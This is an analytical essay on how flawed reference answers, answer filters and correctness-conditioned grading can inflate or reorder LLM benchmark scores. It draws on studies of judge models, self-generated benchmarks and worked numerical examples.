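Many benchmarks give a judge model a reference to help it decide whether an answer or rationale is correct. Evidence suggests that capable judges often follow the reference even when it contains a mistake.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen judges short factual questions with deliberately wrong reference answers. Each judge graded one response that matched the false reference and one that matched the original answer. When the false references were plausible, GPT-5 followed them when grading 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4o did so 77% to 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues had kept only plausible false references that all thirteen judges identified as incorrect, so ignorance of the right answers does not explain GPT-5's grading.

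The judges followed absurd false references less often than plausible ones. When Lee and colleagues replaced each answer with a random one of the same type, GPT-4o graded by the reference only 50% of the time on a set of science questions. Across the experiments, the most common failure was marking a response wrong even though it matched the false reference. Lee and colleagues count this as an error because the judge's task was to follow the reference. That is reasonable when the reference is right, but a judge that reliably follows the reference will also repeat a benchmark's mistakes in its grades. Rationales that pass an answer filter are usually plausible, so they probably resemble the false references that judges followed more often.

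Asking the judge to work out its own answer only partly solves the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helped judges recognize wrong responses when they knew the answer, but judges that were wrong did worse because they used their mistaken answers as references and could penalize correct responses.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found a similar effect in a different task. Their judges checked the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools, such as the ID of a rental car. On one benchmark, Ma and colleagues showed the judges 59 wrong values, each with excerpts from the agent's history in which it appeared. The excerpts raised the average score of the wrong values by 14 to 39 points out of 100, depending on the judge. Three of the four judges then accepted 28 to 49 of the 59, although the largest judge accepted only two.

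Judges' reliance on the reference also makes a good reference very useful. In another test, Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value from the judges but left a wrong value visible. Four judges then did no better than chance at ranking correct values above wrong ones. When a separate model read the full history and wrote a reference without seeing the proposed value, the judges' scores rose to between 98 and nearly 100, where 50 is chance.

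These experiments concern short answers and single values. Flawed references may affect reasoning scores less, because a rationale has many steps and a judge could reject one part of a reference while following most of it. Judges also tend to accept fluent text, so a flawed reference may raise the scores of responses that repeat its flaw more than it lowers the scores of sound alternatives.

#### The same responses with different references

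Bi and colleagues tested more directly how a reference affects reasoning scores. For 40 of VERIFY's puzzles, they had three judges compare the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 with three versions of the human-written reference: the original, one that a language model had expanded into detailed stages, and one that also included human labels for the puzzle's pattern. The table shows the average ratings out of 10 when the judges saw o1's reasoning but not its final choice.

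| Judge | Human reference | Expanded | Expanded, with pattern labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.35 | 6.80 | 6.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6.60 | 8.10 | 7.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.20 | 8.35 | 8.20 |

Expanding the reference raised the 70B DeepSeek judge's rating of the same o1 responses by 1.5 points. The effect was much smaller for the other two judges. All three versions of the reference came from a human solution, so the experiment shows that a reference's form can affect ratings, but it doesn't measure the effect of flaws.

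The ratings were also high for a model that answered only six of the 40 questions correctly. When the 70B DeepSeek judge compared the human reference with its own expanded version, it gave a score of 8.65, only slightly higher than the 8.10 it gave o1. Bi and colleagues conclude that judges overestimate reasoning quality. This seems right, although they asked the judges how well two texts aligned, and texts can agree on most of a puzzle but differ on the step that determines the answer.

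Including o1's final choice raised the ratings from both DeepSeek judges, even though most of the choices were wrong. Bi and colleagues suggest that a final choice makes the reasoning look more complete. But the Llama judge's ratings fell slightly, so the effect may depend on the judge.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

These effects can change a ranking, as an invented example shows. A benchmark has flawed references for 28.9% of its questions, the share that unlimited retrying produced in the earlier 100-question example. On the other questions, models A and B each reason soundly 60% of the time and receive credit whenever they do. On the questions with flawed references, A often makes the same mistakes as the generator, while B often finds sound reasoning that the reference does not contain.

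| Questions | A sound | A credited | B sound | B credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reference (71.1%) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flawed reference (28.9%) | 10% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| All questions | 46% | 63% | 57% | 46% |

Model B reasons soundly on 57% of all questions and model A on 46%, but the benchmark scores A at 63% and B at 46%. The error in each score is the share of flawed references multiplied by the difference between how often the model gets credit on those questions and how often its reasoning on them is sound. A's error is 0.289 × (0.70 − 0.10), so its score is about 17 points too high. B's error is 0.289 × (0.10 − 0.50), so its score is about 12 points too low.

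The two errors largely cancel in the average, which is only about 3 points too high. A builder who checked whether average scores looked reasonable could easily miss the problem.

The figures for A and B are deliberately extreme, but fewer flawed references can also reverse a ranking. If 28.9% of references are flawed and A still earns credit 60 percentage points more often than B on those questions, B needs a lead of more than 24 points on the other questions to stay ahead overall. If only 4.6% are flawed, as in the earlier audit example, a lead of 3 points is enough. Flawed references can therefore reverse small differences between leading models much more easily than large ones.

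### Models that share the generator's mistakes

The example assumes that some models resemble the generator more than others. The closest match is probably the generator itself. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this case by having seven models each write a mathematics benchmark and a language benchmark, then testing every model on every benchmark. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. They compared this ratio with the model's ratio on an established human-annotated benchmark.

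On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics benchmark and 0.058 higher on its own language benchmark. If the average model scores 50%, an increase of 0.103 equals about 5 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes. A model might do better on questions in its own writing style, on topics it knows well, or against answer labels that contain its own mistakes. To isolate the labels, they had each model supply the answers to human-written questions, then tested it against those answers. This raised the ratio by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language, far more than style or topic did. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language to wrong labels. (The three effects add up to more than the measured bias, so these shares are approximate.)

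A benchmark that takes its gold answers from an exam avoids this problem for answers, but not necessarily for reasoning. A model that cancels digits when it writes the reference will probably do so again when tested, and the scorer will count the flawed reasoning as a match. Yuan and colleagues did not test reasoning steps, so the size of the effect on reasoning could be quite different.

One proposed remedy is to have several models rephrase one another's questions, compare answers before settling on a label, and contribute to a combined benchmark. A benchmark gets more weight if its results agree with the combined results. This raised the average correlation with human-annotated benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The approach resembles the use of four generators for CRYSTAL, although it can't remove mistakes that all the models share.

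#### A case with little visible bias

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much less sign of bias in *AutoCodeBench*. They used DeepSeek models to write programming problems, solutions and tests, and to filter the results. They suspected that this might favor DeepSeek models, so they tracked five models' scores as they filtered 3,600 problems.

When the easiest problems were removed, the only change in the rankings was that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 swapped third and fourth place. When DeepSeek-R1 then removed problems with faulty tests, its own score rose by 7.5 points, compared with 7.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.8 for o3, and 5.9 for DeepSeek-V3. Chou and colleagues conclude that there may be some bias toward DeepSeek but that its effect is minimal.

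This is reasonable evidence that the filters did not strongly favor DeepSeek. It is weaker evidence about bias in the problems themselves, because DeepSeek wrote them before the first measurement. A bias from that stage would appear in every set of scores, so finding it would require comparing them with scores on problems from another source. Chou and colleagues also obtained the expected outputs by running code, which limits the kind of error that mattered most in the SILENCER experiment.

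### Whether errors affect all models equally

Some benchmark builders accept that their references contain errors but argue that the rankings are still valid. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, make this argument for 57,750 engineering questions and answers written by GPT-5 Mini, which they could not filter by answer correctness because they had no independent gold answers. They say that systematic errors in the references affect all models equally.

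If flawed references raise every model's score by 5 points, the models' ranking doesn't change. If all models earn equal credit on the questions with flawed references, their overall ranking matches their ranking on the other questions, which is enough for a builder who cares only about that ranking. But the differences between their scores shrink. If 28.9% of references are flawed, a 10-point lead on the other questions becomes a lead of about 7 points overall.

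The premise fails when some models share the reference's mistakes more often than others do, as A does in the invented example. It can also fail when flawed references are concentrated on hard questions, where an answer filter tends to leave them. Strong models are more likely to solve those questions with sound reasoning, so they can lose more credit when the reference is wrong.

Evidence from fact-checking suggests that unsound reasoning does not benefit all models equally. In *SMART*, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026) tested models on 577 scientific claims that the models had to support or refute. The models often refuted a claim merely because they had no evidence for it. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, they used this argument on 23% to 78% of the claims in one collection, depending on the model.

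Vallurupalli and Ferraro therefore had a judge model read the rationales for verdicts on false claims and removed the "refute" verdicts that their rationales did not adequately support. This lowered measured accuracy by 3.5% to 46.3% with ordinary prompting, and by 0.6% to 26.1% with their own system, which collects relevant facts before reaching a verdict. Smaller models generally lost more than larger ones.

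The study concerns the tested models' verdicts, not the references, and its results depend on a single judge. The check covered only false claims, so it could detect unsupported refutations but not unsupported endorsements. Still, it shows that the amount of unsupported reasoning behind correct answers can differ greatly between models. If a generator uses the same unsupported argument, the accepted references for false claims will favor the models that use it most.

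#### The evidence from ERI itself

Naser and colleagues say that the generator, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline. But OpenAI made the generator (GPT-5 Mini), the highest-scoring model (GPT-5) and one of the three judges (GPT-4.1 Mini). The models are not as independent as Naser and colleagues suggest, though this does not show that GPT-5's lead is false.

They also report that the ranking was the same with each of the three judges. This is good evidence against bias from one judge, but all three used the same references, so an error in a reference could affect them all in the same way.

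Naser and colleagues also argue from agreement among strong models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 out of 5 on 68.8% of the items. If a reference were wrong, they reason, at least one of these models would disagree with it and score low. All three scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of items, and they treat this percentage as an upper limit on the share of references that contain invented information.

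This method probably finds many obvious mistakes, but it does not give an upper limit on the share of flawed references. If the strong models make the same mistake as the generator, their responses will match the wrong reference and score well. A lenient judge could also give a high score to a response that differs from the reference. The 1.7% is better understood as the share of references that most need checking.

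The size of the gaps between models' average scores is a stronger defense of the broad ranking. GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.31 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.96. Two models' scores on any one item can differ by at most 4 points, so even if every flawed reference gave GPT-5 that full advantage over Llama, 38% of the references would have to be flawed to explain the gap. But flaws in 17% of the references would explain GPT-5's whole lead over Claude if each gave GPT-5 a 1-point advantage. ERI therefore gives good evidence that GPT-5 is better than Llama 3.1 8B at these questions, but weaker evidence that it is better than Claude Sonnet 4.

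### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have scored the same models on the same questions against both answer-filtered and expert-written references. There is fairly good evidence that filters accept unsound rationales, that judges follow references, and that models share mistakes. But nobody appears to have directly measured how much this inflates scores, and estimating it from the separate studies would require a lot of guesswork.

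A researcher could run the experiment without much difficulty by starting with questions that already have expert-written reasoning, such as the 449 in *Classroom Final Exam*. A model would generate a second set of reference reasoning for the same questions, filtered to keep only reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The same judge would then score several models against both sets. Some of those models should come from the generator's family, since their scores seem most likely to be inflated.

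A difference between the two sets of scores would not by itself show that unsound references caused it. In the VERIFY comparison, expanding a human reference could change a rating by 1.5 points, so differences in length or detail might also explain the gap. Experts should therefore also judge a sample of the tested models' rationales without either reference. Their judgments would show which set of references gives scores closer to the rationales' actual soundness.

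### Questions that drop out

Builders can avoid some flawed references by dropping every question for which no rationale passes the filter, but this makes the remaining set easier. In the earlier 100-question example, allowing only one attempt per question keeps about 60 of the 70 easy questions and only 9 of the 30 hard ones.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly. It scores 72% on the full benchmark and 82% on the smaller one. A stronger model that answers 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly scores 84.5% on the full benchmark and about 91% on the smaller one. Both models score higher on the smaller benchmark, and the gap between the models shrinks from 12.5 points to about 8.

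Dropping the questions that the generator fails may also favor models that resemble it, since they will tend to fail the same questions. A model with different strengths could have answered some of those questions correctly, but it gets no credit for them.

There seems to be no direct study of dropping questions that lack an accepted rationale, but the AutoCodeBench results show how much filtering can change scores. Chou and colleagues first removed problems that a moderately capable model solved in all ten attempts, which lowered the five tested models' scores by 18 to 23 points. Removing problems with faulty tests then raised them by 4.9 to 7.5 points. This increase may be a correction, because a correct program can fail a faulty test. Where the gold answers are reliable, benchmark builders can show the effect of dropping questions by reporting model scores with and without them.

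### Grading reasoning only when the answer is right

A benchmark may also grade a model's reasoning only on questions the model answered correctly. This saves work and avoids giving credit for reasoning that led to a wrong answer. However, the score then covers only part of each model's reasoning, and which part depends on the questions that model answered correctly.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact expression for the effect. Let *C* be 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 when the reasoning has the property that the researcher wants to measure. The average over all questions is E[*A*], and the average over correct answers is E[*AC*]/E[*C*]. The difference between them is

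gap = E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1)

Cov(*A*, *C*) is the covariance, which is positive when the property is more common among correct answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and its reasoning is sound for 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones. Its reasoning is then sound on 50% of all questions but on 80% of those it answered correctly. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15, and dividing it by 0.50, the share of questions answered correctly, gives the gap of 30 points.

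The same formula gives the benefit of an answer filter, where a large gap is desirable, but the gap is an error when the purpose is to measure how well a tested model reasons in general.

Pan and Pan measured the gap for faithfulness, not soundness. They gave models arithmetic tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, then changed an intermediate value and presented the edited task separately. A response counted as faithful if the model's answer changed to the new correct value. The table shows the four models that failed at least one original task.

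| Model | Original tasks correct | Faithful, all tasks | Faithful, correct answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

All four gaps are positive, but only those for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are clearly above zero. The GLM-5.3 result is the most reliable because it comes from 1,000 tasks, compared with 100 to 300 for the others. Pan and Pan counted missing and unreadable responses as unfaithful. This made the gaps somewhat larger, but all four remained positive without those responses.

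Part of the gap comes from task difficulty. GLM-5.3 was both more accurate and more faithful on tasks with fewer operations. In a statistical breakdown, differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of its gap, but Pan and Pan could not identify the cause of the rest.

The selection also changes the order of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first when all tasks count, but third when only correct answers do. The top three scores in the restricted comparison are within one point of each other, so the selection removes DeepSeek's lead but doesn't clearly put it behind the other two. The gap could differ for soundness or on tasks other than arithmetic.

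Pan and Pan recommend using all responses whenever the property can be measured for all of them. This is usually possible for reasoning scores, because a judge or an expert can assess the steps of a rationale that ends in the wrong answer. If a builder has the resources to grade only correct answers, comparing models on the questions they all answered correctly would help. Those questions will be easier than average, but they will be the same for every model.
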